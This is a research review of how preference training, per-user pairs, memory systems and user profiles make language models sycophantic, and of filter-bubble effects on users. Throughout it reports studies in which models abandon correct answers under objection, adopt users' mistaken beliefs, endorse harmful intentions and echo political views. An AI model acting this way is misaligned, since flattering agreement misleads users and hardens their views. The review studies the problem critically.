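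The 92% figure somewhat overstates SFT's share, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still score about 50% on the Perez benchmark, where each question has two options. Counting only the score above 50%, 83% of Tülu 3's later sycophancy was already present after SFT.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction associated with sycophancy in each model's internal activity and measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. SFT data and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets. This comparison is less convincing than the benchmarks, because DPO learns from the difference between two responses. The average content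 of the pairs therefore matters less than whether the chosen response is more sycophantic than the rejected one. By the researchers' own measure, the chosen responses were more sycophantic in all three model families.

The sycophancy that comes from the SFT data may also originate in human preferences, because frontier models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of that data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. Their evidence shows that fixing only the preference stage will leave most of the sycophancy in place, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as its cause.

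### Learning to agree from neutral pairs

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of DPO in OLMo 3, one of the same models. They asked it multiple-choice questions and objected to its correct answers. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

The score on SycEval, a similar-sounding test, rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The most likely reason is that SycEval applies stronger pressure. Blank and colleagues used short objections, such as "Are you sure?", while SycEval's rebuttals escalate to detailed arguments and citations. A model that already gives in to those most of the time has less room to get worse. For Tülu 3, both groups found that DPO slightly reduced this behaviour.

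The OLMo 3 pairs did not reward agreement. A grader found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. The chosen and rejected responses differed in which models wrote them. In nearly half of the pairs, the large Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the very small Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection.

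The DPO loss suggests why this matters. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the models behind the chosen and rejected responses give to a response $y$. If one of two responses came from each model, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)/p_R(y_1)}{p_C(y_2)/p_R(y_2)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of $\log(p_C/p_R)$. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimal model gives

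$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO therefore favours any behaviour that the first model shows more often than the second, whether or not anyone wanted it. The formula covers only prompts like those in the data, and hardly any of those contain a user's objection, but experiments have found that the behaviour carries over to objections.

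The experiments support it well. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reduced this to 0.6%. Across 15 combinations of models, the log of the ratio between their rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. Six other methods that contrast good and bad responses, including KTO and IPO, produced at least as large an increase as DPO. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help.

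Blank and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and only one kind of sycophancy. Still, their results go against both the usual explanation and its critics. Preference training can make a model much more sycophantic even when nobody has shown a preference for agreement.

### Whose preferences the pairs record

Preference training can also reduce sycophancy if the labels account for other people as well as the user. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained four models on requests for personal advice. For each request, a model lists the people whom the advice could affect and simulates whether each of them, and the user, would accept a given response. If someone asks whether they can let an AI write their conference reviews, for example, the list includes the researchers whose papers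 are under review. The chosen response in each pair is one that everyone accepts, and the rejected response is one that at least one person vetoes. The loss is DPO's with an extra term that raises the probability of the chosen response.

After this training, the models endorsed statements of intent to cause harm 3.4% of the time on average, down from 34.4%. When other Reddit users had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. Per-user pairs are the opposite extreme, because they record only the preferences of the person asking for advice.

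### From pooled pairs to per-user pairs

The Meta audit and the stage-by-stage measurements concern pooled data, and there are several reasons to expect per-user pairs to have different effects. First, opposed opinions can cancel out in a pool, much as the opposed tastes in P-SOUPS did. If half of all users support a rent cap, half oppose it, and their questions don't reveal their views, a pooled model learns to take neither side, but a personalised model can learn to take each user's side. This is an inference from the DPO loss, not an experimental result.

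The inference applies more to particular opinions than to agreement in general. If users state their views in their questions, everyone prefers the response that agrees with them, so their choices share a pattern even when pooled. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn this pattern from data that contain both sides of an issue. Pooling therefore offers some protection against a model that guesses a user's politics, but little against one that agrees with whatever the user has just said.

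The 55% figure for Chatbot Arena could also be an average over people with very different preferences. If one person in ten always preferred inappropriate agreement and the rest were indifferent, the figure would still be 55%, but training on per-user pairs would give that tenth a model that always agrees with them.

People may also judge responses to their own questions less critically. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training produces more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because people favour responses that match their own beliefs. In per-user pairs from real conversations, the same person nearly always does both. The Meta audit supports the conjecture only weakly. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, and their preference for agreement with invalid moral claims was by far the strongest,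 but the overall gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF.

The findings about SFT probably carry over, since per-user training starts from the same kind of model. After SFT, the models in the stage-by-stage study gave up correct answers in more than half of the SycEval tests, so they would offer little protection as reference models. If the rates for individual questions are similar, $p_1p_0$ is close to its maximum, and a user's preference for agreement would have nearly its full effect.

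A personalised model could also pick up sycophancy from the models that wrote the responses. In PRISM, people chose between replies from different models. Someone who wants well-informed answers may mostly choose the replies of larger models, which Blank and colleagues found are often more sycophantic. DPO could then teach the personalised model to give in to objections, even though the user never chose a reply for agreeing with them. This might help explain why P-DPO and ordinary DPO both raised sycophancy in Kirk and colleagues' study of PRISM's participants.

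That study comes closest to a direct test. A search of recent papers found no experiment designed to train a model on per-user pairs and then measure whether it mirrors its user's opinions or accepts their mistakes. Kirk and colleagues scored sycophancy in free conversations, where users may rarely have said anything false.

A direct test would also have to separate sycophancy from successful personalisation. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, warn that tests with invented personas can confuse the two, and that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. A model that recommends vegetarian restaurants to a vegetarian is personalising correctly, and arguably so is one that argues a user's side when asked to. Testing whether a model agrees with false claims is safer, because the correct answer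 doesn't depend on who is asking.

Researchers could simulate two groups of users with the same tastes in length and tone, but have only one group consistently choose responses that agree with them. They would train a P-DPO model on both groups, then present it with the same false claims under each user's identifier. Because the claims and the shared weights would be the same, any difference in agreement would come from what the model had learned about the user. Training a model on the same pairs with ordinary DPO would show how much of the agreement comes from pooling the two groups' preferences alone.

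## User profiles, memory and agreement

Developers can also personalise a finished model by putting text about the user in its prompt, as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do with their memory features. Experiments on such text leave the model's weights unchanged, so they can't show what happens when a user's preference for agreement becomes training data. They are still relevant to FSPO and persona tailoring, which train a model to rely on such text. In persona tailoring, the reference model also receives the persona, so if a persona already makes agreement more likely, training starts from that higher probability. Training could correct this, but only if some of the chosen responses disagree with the user. The experiments are less relevant to P-DPO, which represents users with embeddings that don't correspond to words.

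### Personal advice after two weeks of conversation

Most studies of user profiles use invented users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real conversations from 38 US college students. For two weeks, the students asked the researchers' chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, whatever they would normally ask an AI. Each student sent an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation.

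The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. These came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and in all ten cases other Reddit users had said yes. In one, the user keeps finding hair in a friend's cooking and asks whether it was wrong to suggest a hairnet. Jain and colleagues counted a response as agreement sycophancy if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the responses and matched the majority view of three people on 81.5% of a sample.

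Each model gave advice under three conditions: with no context, with a student's whole conversation in the prompt, and with a memory profile that a model had drawn from that conversation. The table shows the share of sycophantic responses without context and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
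| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore found no fault in about 75% of responses, up from 30%. The changes are regression estimates for students who were neither men nor liberal, and only eight of the 38 students were in that group. But Jain and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or political leaning.

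Oddly, a profile had more effect than the conversation it came from, although the profile contains less information. One likely reason is that the prompt containing the profile also told the model to base its response on the user's personality traits. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information. They could have tested this by giving the model the same instruction with an empty profile.

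Sycophancy rose even when the researchers filled the prompt with synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained no information about the student. The increase was 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The Llama 4 Scout result is weak evidence, however, because the model produced nonsense with 55% of the synthetic conversations and 38% of the students' own, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

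The rates without context are also hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the Reddit posts so that any student could plausibly have sent them, which may have removed the details that made the writer look bad. Many people would see nothing wrong with suggesting a hairnet, for example.

### Mirroring political views

Jain and colleagues use the term perspective sycophancy for responses that mirror the user's viewpoint too closely. To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explain a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes. The students saw one explanation written with their conversation in the prompt and one written without it, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each reflected their political views.

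On average, adding the conversation made no significant difference. But the models also wrote a paragraph guessing each student's politics, which the student rated for accuracy from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model had declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy went with explanations 0.20 points closer to the student's views for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

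This makes sense, because a model can't mirror a view it hasn't detected. Many of the conversations revealed little about the user's politics. One student, for example, had discussed only statistics, lab results and professional writing. One model offered no guess about that student's politics, and the other guessed that the student was a pragmatic centrist.

The size of the effect is less certain because the regression doesn't seem to adjust for how generously each student rates in general. A student who gives everything high marks would rate both the guess and the explanations highly, which could account for part of the relationship.

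Per-user pairs could supply the information that these conversations lacked, if even a few of someone's choices concerned politics.

### Matching and mismatched profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested which parts of the context affect inappropriate agreement. They used the SycoDrift messages and the same grader as in their study of preference data. Fourteen models answered each message under 13 conditions. The prompt could include a one-paragraph profile of the invented person who wrote the message, or of someone chosen to be as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. It could also include a conversation of about 32,000 tokens between the profile and the message. For the main conditions, the table gives the average change in inappropriate agreement compared with the message alone.

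| Text before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +7.0 |
| Mismatched profile | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Maths, science and coding conversation | −1.5 |
| Matching profile, then maths, science and coding conversation | +2.4 |
| Same person's conversation | +1.7 |
| Different person's conversation | +2.2 |
| Matching profile, then same person's conversation | +3.5 |

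The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase occurred in all 14 models and ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes messages.

The profile had less effect when it was further from the question. Adding it raised inappropriate agreement by only 3.9 points after a long technical conversation. The increase was 1.8 points after the person's own conversation, perhaps because that conversation had already revealed much of what was in the profile.

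Giving models a different person's conversation increased inappropriate agreement slightly more than giving them the user's own. Personal conversation therefore seems to make models more agreeable even when it contains no information about the user. Inappropriate agreement still rose by 2.4 points when only about 10% of the conversation was personal and the rest was technical.

The contrast between matching and mismatched profiles is harder to apply to real memory systems. The researchers wrote each message to suit the person in the matching profile, so that profile makes the message sound more believable. For the student whose college essay contains a doubtful statistic, a profile of an anxious student gives the model extra reasons to be kind, while a profile of a retired engineer looks like a mistake. Real memories, such as the user's favourite food or the name of their dog, often neither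 fit the message nor conflict with it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and don't claim that it measures how often the problem occurs in practice.

### Warmth and independence

A model can sympathise with someone without accepting their account of a problem. For example, if a user is upset that a friend has stopped replying to messages, a response can acknowledge that this hurts and still suggest that the friend may be busy. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) therefore measured affective alignment separately from epistemic alignment. The first covers emotional validation and cautious, indirect language, and the second is whether the model adopts the user's beliefs or gives up its own position.

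The researchers tested nine models on five datasets. GPT-4o wrote 500 user descriptions from randomly chosen attributes such as age, job, education level and personality traits. A smaller model, GPT-4o Mini, then compared responses written with and without a description. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the personalised response showed more of each quality, so 50% means the description made no difference.

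| Task | Emotional validation | Hedging | Acceptance of the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Moral judgement | 64% | 68% | 51% |

The descriptions made responses warmer and more hedged in both tasks. But in personal advice, they also made the models much more likely to question how the user saw the problem. In moral judgements, they did not change how much the models accepted the user's framing or blamed the user.

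The opposite happened in debates, where each model received a position to defend and the user then said only that they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. When the model had a description of the user, its reply was more open to the user's view than its reply without one in 68% of comparisons after agreement and 73% after disagreement. In a follow-up test on one model, age, gender and similar facts alone produced this effect, but neutral text did not.

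Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role. A model acting as an adviser uses information about the user to diagnose their problem, whereas one acting as a peer uses it to find common ground. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in their questions and in what the judge measured. Giving a model the same question in both roles would be a better test, but nobody did this.

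The independence in personal advice may also be less valuable than it sounds. The researchers had removed the background from each question, so the model had little to go on beyond a random description of the user. If it questioned someone's complaint about a flatmate because the user was described as anxious, its reason for disagreeing was poor. Conversely, becoming more open to another view in a debate isn't necessarily sycophantic, especially when the model was assigned its initial position.

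Sustained arguments had a clearer effect. Kelley and Riedl had two copies of Qwen3 235B argue for ten rounds, with one defending a position and the other challenging it. Giving the defender a description of its challenger didn't significantly change how often it switched sides. It switched significantly more often when the challenger also drew on invented personal experiences. The same happened when the defender was supporting a user's long-term goal against what the user wanted at that moment. The user's statements therefore affected the model more than the description of the user did.

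Kelley and Riedl took their moral questions from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues' conflicts, but found that user descriptions didn't make models less likely to blame the user. The studies used different models, but the difference in prompts may matter more. Jain and colleagues told the model to use the profile, while Kelley and Riedl gave no instructions on how to use the description. This fits Jain and colleagues' suspicion that the instruction caused much of the effect they found.

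Some evidence also suggests that models respond to signs that a user wants approval. In the debates, they were more open to users whose descriptions suggested a preference for validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. Without a profile, models were slightly less likely to agree inappropriately with the people who most wanted validation, but this difference disappeared when the models had a matching profile.

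### What memory systems keep

A memory system extracts short notes from a conversation, stores them, and retrieves some of them for later prompts. If it records a user's mistake but not the correction that followed, the later prompt will be misleading. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Writer, tests whether this happens with three commercial systems.

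They simulated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief and the assistant politely corrects it. In one, the user insists that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant explains that it pairs with thymine. A model then answers an exam question on the subject, with either the whole conversation or the system's notes in its prompt. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without any context but answered with the user's mistake when given it.

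Other conversations were about moral choices, and in them the user defended a view that would justify the worse of two actions. The table gives the sycophancy rates for these conversations.

| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 41% | 35% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 40% | 22% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6% | 55% | 48% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16% | 70% | 61% | 32% |
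| MiniMax 2.5 | 9% | 47% | 31% | 17% |

In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT 5.1 was the only model that neither kind of student context changed. GPT-5.2 is a close successor to it, so the GPT 5.1 result may not mean that newer models are immune.

The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.5% to 4.3%, and Qwen 3.5's rose the most, from 3.5% to 14.4%. The rate fell slightly for MiniMax 2.5 with MemOS. Models may treat moral views, but not factual claims such as those about DNA, as something users can decide for themselves.

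Several further tests support the idea that memory systems lose corrections. With Mem0, sycophancy was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral view (44%) or firmly criticised it (42%). With Zep, which seems to keep more of what the assistant said, criticism reduced sycophancy from 25% to 16%. When users themselves admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 7%.

Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary that covered both sides of the conversation reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 41% to 13%, although the summary was about as short as a memory system's notes. The change didn't make the model worse at recalling facts from long conversations. But the method had no way to update the summaries, so they would probably become less reliable as a user's history grew.

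Lost corrections are only part of the explanation. Bensal and colleagues gave models the complete text of a conversation, and sycophancy on the moral questions was 21% when the text was presented as stored memories and 13% when it came with a minimal prompt. As with the memory profiles in Jain and colleagues' study, the way a prompt introduces information about the user seems to affect how far the model follows that information.

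Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *MemSyco-Bench* that giving a model the whole conversation can reduce its accuracy almost as much as giving it notes from a memory system. They tested seven memory systems on factual questions related to something the user had once said, such as that their school had taught them that the Great Wall is visible from space. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 74% with no memory to between 56% and 63% with the memory systems, and to 62% with the whole conversation. This result may differ from Bensal and colleagues' because the assistant in their conversations had corrected the user, so the full text contained the right answer as well as the wrong one.

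A model may retrieve the right memory and still use it badly. When three of the systems were paired with a smaller model, 61% to 62% of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Xiang and colleagues also told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate. With the whole conversation in the prompt, the instruction raised accuracy by 32 points when a memory conflicted with the evidence. But across the set-ups they tested, it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on questions where the model should have used the user's preferences.

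### Why the sizes of the effects aren't comparable

The highest figure comes from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models with between 4 and 16 memories in their system prompts. The median model failed the sycophancy test about 97% of the time. But the researchers had used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that reliably made models fail. They also generated three responses to each question and counted a failure if any was sycophantic. A model that fails 60% of the time on each independent attempt would fail this test 94% of the time. The result shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary responses are sycophantic.

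The other headline figures also measure different things. Jain and colleagues' 45 points is the largest change in any of five models, measured on ten conflicts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 7 points is an average over 14 models, some of which hardly ever agreed inappropriately, on thousands of messages designed to provoke agreement. Kelley and Riedl's 70% for hedging is how often a description made a response more hedged, not the share of responses that hedged. A very slight increase in every response would score 100%.

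GPT-5.2's results depended heavily on the test. With Mem0, it adopted the user's mistake on 4% of science questions and 41% of moral ones. On PersistBench, it failed 59% of the time, the lowest failure rate of the 18 models.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the questions and the grader stay the same. To test whether per-user training adds to the effect of a profile, researchers could give the same profiles and messages to a model before and after FSPO or persona tailoring, and grade both sets of responses the same way.

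## Filter bubbles: what has been measured

The worry about filter bubbles combines three claims: that a personalised model offers each user a narrower range of content, that users' views shift or harden as a result, and that society loses common ground. Each can be true without the next. Someone whose assistant suggests only Italian restaurants sees fewer options, but may still like other food just as much.

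### Fewer useful options

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) give an example of narrowing in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* A parent who likes high-protein food asks for fresh, healthy dishes for a child who has started to enjoy vegetables. GPT-4.1 suggested no plain vegetable dishes, only ones with added protein: chicken and vegetable rolls, tofu stew, an omelette, beef salad and a stir-fry with shrimp.

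Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, called this preference narrowing and measured it in 13 models. They combined 100 open-ended requests for advice with 50 user profiles. For each request, they pooled the distinct answers given to all users, typically about 20, and had a language model mark which ones would be useful to each user. The score, useful-item recall, is the share of a user's useful answers that the tested model offers. If 15 answers would be useful to someone and the model offers six, recall is 40%, regardless of how well those six suit the person.

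| Text added to the prompt | Average recall | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 71.3–87.4% |
| User profile | 43.5% | 34.2–52.9% |
| Retrieved memories | 55.0% | 37.2–85.1% |
| Both | 39.6% | 22.1–50.7% |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as an average degradation of 41.7%, but the figure is in percentage points (81.3 minus 39.6). In relative terms, recall fell by roughly half.

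Other figures in the same paper suggest much less narrowing. A regression on 800 responses estimated that a profile lowers recall by 0.055 (5.5 percentage points if recall runs from 0 to 1) and that memories lower it by 0.025. In a separate test of how many memories to retrieve, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 62.5% with a profile and three memories, but the main results give 30.6% for the same model with what seems to be the same set-up. Recall fell in all 13 models, so the fall is fairly certain, but its size is not.

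The missing options also varied by user. When asked about common kinds of side income, the models mostly suggested work such as online surveys to users aged 22 or under, suggested selling crafts more often to women, and were less likely to suggest consulting to people in poor health. This is worrying because the question was about what is common, and the answer doesn't depend on the user. However, the analysis covered one question with 42 possible answers and several user traits, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

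People who rated the responses hardly noticed the loss of options. Their average usefulness rating fell from 4.6 out of 5 without personalisation to 4.3 with a profile and memories. The missing options may have mattered little, but people also find it hard to notice that an option is missing if they have never seen it.

### The same answer again and again

In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used preferences from real conversations. For example, if a user had shown a preference for writing a certain kind of cloud program in Python, the test might be to recommend a programming language for a quite different job, where Python is a reasonable answer but not the only one.

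The researchers asked each of 1,000 such questions ten times and counted the substantively different answers. Averaged over six models and five memory systems, this number was 25% lower than without memory. All ten answers were the same for about 34% of questions, compared with 6% without memory. Entropy, which also reflects how evenly the answers are spread, fell by 34%. (Ten answers that split five to five and ten that split nine to one both contain two different answers, but their entropies are 1 bit and 0.47 bits.)

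Putting the user's whole history in the prompt did not reduce diversity on average. Memory systems did, perhaps because they pick out the relevant preference and place it next to the question, while a full history surrounds it with up to 30,000 tokens of other conversation. The memory systems' loss of diversity also tended to shrink as users' histories grew. With one system, A-Mem, the loss fell from 1.39 answers when the history contained only the relevant conversation to 0.54 when the researchers started from 100 other conversations.

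A person usually asks a question only once, so they would not see the drop in diversity directly. Over time, they might notice that the assistant keeps returning to the same preference. Tan and colleagues selected questions that had many good answers and were related to a stored preference, so their figures don't measure how much memory narrows answers to ordinary questions.

In both experiments, the information about the user was in the prompt. Training on per-user pairs could narrow responses further, and P-DPO's empty summaries are an extreme case of such narrowing. But the experiments on P-DPO and FSPO did not measure how many useful options the trained models left out.

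### Arguing with a chatbot that gives way

A narrower range of content matters more if it changes what people think. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 US adults and gave each a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. A control group read a single statement against their view and could search the web. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against them. For half of these, the prompt also included their initial argument on the topic, their general opinions, and personal details such as age and occupation.

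The table shows how far each side moved, on average, on a five-point scale. The paper reports that 259 people were analysed, but the three groups add up to 249.

| Group | People | Person's movement | Model's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static statement | 83 | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Neither chatbot changed people's opinions significantly more than the static statement did. The chatbots' positions shifted more than the participants' did, usually towards neutral, and participants noticed only part of this shift.

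Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts in both the model and people, but their evidence is weak. The personalised model moved 0.29 points further than the standard one. The standard error of that difference is about 0.17, by a rough calculation from the reported standard deviations, so a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The corresponding difference for people, 0.06 points, could easily be due to chance.

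The experiment also can't show whether views hardened, because it measured how far people moved but not in which direction. And both chatbots started out opposed to the user, which few personal assistants do. The result is more useful as evidence that even a model instructed to disagree may largely stop doing so within ten minutes.

### When the chatbot agrees

Experiments with deliberately agreeable chatbots are a better test of whether chatbots harden people's views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts caused this effect, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. A model could therefore harden someone's views through its choice of facts,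 without any flattery.

A user doesn't have to be gullible to be misled by one-sided evidence. Suppose ten equally strong facts bear on a question, five on each side, and each fact doubles the odds of the view it supports. Someone who starts undecided will stay undecided after hearing all ten, but will reach odds of 32 to 1 after hearing only the five on one side and taking them for a fair selection. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a formal model by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which an agreeable chatbot misleads even a perfectly rational user.

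Users themselves also tend to look for information that supports their existing views, which psychologists call selective exposure. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, found that people asked more one-sided questions with conversational search than with ordinary web search. When the model shared the user's opinion, this bias was stronger and people's opinions became more polarised than with a neutral model. A model with the opposite opinion did little to reduce either effect, although participants wrote more balanced essays afterwards.

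*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed their view, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that reinforced their view. But only 83 people took part, and the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots was not statistically significant.

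Ordinary chatbots can have similar effects without knowing anything about the user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to confirm people's guesses. An experiment on personalisation therefore needs to compare the personalised model with one that has no information about the user. Most of the experiments on agreeable chatbots were not designed to make that comparison.

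### Studies that last longer than a conversation

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but a filter bubble would presumably take months to form. The longer studies have mostly measured other things. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured outcomes such as emotional dependence. The type of chatbot and conversation made no overall difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

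Researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a model for advice on five consecutive days (*Tailored to you*, 2026). Some used a model that had access to their earlier conversations, some used one that had access to their survey answers, and some used one with no personalisation. Several changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use, but personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

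*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month field experiment, argues that no such experiment has adequately tested how real chatbot use affects political attitudes. It is therefore unknown whether a personalised model hardens its users' views over a similar period.

### Lessons from recommender systems

People made similar predictions about recommender systems, but the measured effects have often been smaller than they feared. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site that resembled YouTube and controlled its recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, narrower, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes in the short term.

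One possible reason is that people come to a video with opinions formed over years from family, friends and other media. The same is true of chatbot users, which is a good reason to doubt that a few weeks of narrower responses would transform anyone's politics.

Still, a conversational model could have stronger effects than a recommender system. A recommender selects from videos and articles that other people made, whereas a language model writes the content itself and can adapt every argument to the user. It can also answer objections, and it often gives a single response where a feed shows several items side by side. Because the conversation is private, nobody else is likely to point out what the model leaves out.

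Other differences could make a chatbot's effects weaker. A user can ask for the best argument on the other side and get it within seconds. Chatbots may also moderate users' views. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested the most widely used chatbots for the *Financial Times* and found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions.

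### Common ground

The argument about society is that people need some shared facts and some exposure to each other's reasons to settle disagreements, and they may lose both if everyone's assistant gives them a different account of the news. Jiang and colleagues warn that such personal echo chambers could undermine democratic debate. These echo chambers would also be harder to detect than those on social media, because each consists of private conversations.

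There is very little direct evidence on whether language models create filter bubbles. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 US participants discussed policy questions with language models, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican did not change significantly (+0.03). In earlier deliberative polls, where people learn about an issue and discuss it with each other, the gap had shrunk by 0.31. If conversations with models replaced conversations between people, society could lose this narrowing effect even if the models did not polarise anyone.

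Chatbots can reduce polarisation when researchers design them to. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found effects that lasted a month in experiments with 811 and 838 people. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) found a similar result with chatbots that argued against people's most polarised views. But a model that learns from its user's choices may not keep disagreeing in this way, because many users would choose more agreeable responses.

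Personalisation could also make society more diverse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that pooled training spreads the dominant group's norms and reduces the diversity of perspectives in public debate. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that models which learn from people and then influence them could lock in a whole group's beliefs.

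Suppose a question has ten good answers. A pooled model gives everyone the same three, so nobody sees the other seven. A personalised model gives each person two of the ten. If these choices are spread evenly and at random, all ten answers remain in circulation, but 62% of pairs of people have no answer in common. A measure such as useful-item recall captures the drop from three answers to two per person, but not the wider range of answers across society or the loss of common ground.

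### The feedback loop

Per-user training could turn a small initial bias into a large one, because the model's responses help to produce its next training data:

1. A user chooses between responses, and each choice becomes a per-user pair.
2. Training on these pairs makes the model favour responses like the chosen ones.
3. The user sees more responses of this kind and fewer alternatives.
4. What they see changes what they believe or prefer.
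5. They choose between the new model's responses, and these choices become the next set of pairs.

Responses can narrow even if the user's preferences never change. Suppose someone prefers agreement to correction 55% of the time, beta is 0.5, and the two responses start out equally likely. After training, the optimal model agrees 60% of the time. If the developer always trains against the original reference model, this figure stays at 60% even as the user makes more choices of the same kind. But if each round's model becomes the reference for the next, every round multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.5, and after five rounds the model agrees 88% of the time.

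A narrower model also produces less informative pairs. Once both responses in every pair agree with the user, the user's choices can no longer show that he or she would sometimes prefer to be corrected.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds changing preferences to the mathematics. A platform repeatedly retrains its model on outputs that users selected, with or without a fixed set of real data, and exposure to the model's outputs shifts users' preferences. The loop reaches equilibrium when both the model and the preferences stop changing. Where a real system would settle presumably depends on how strongly exposure changes preferences, which the experiments on chatbots don't reliably estimate.

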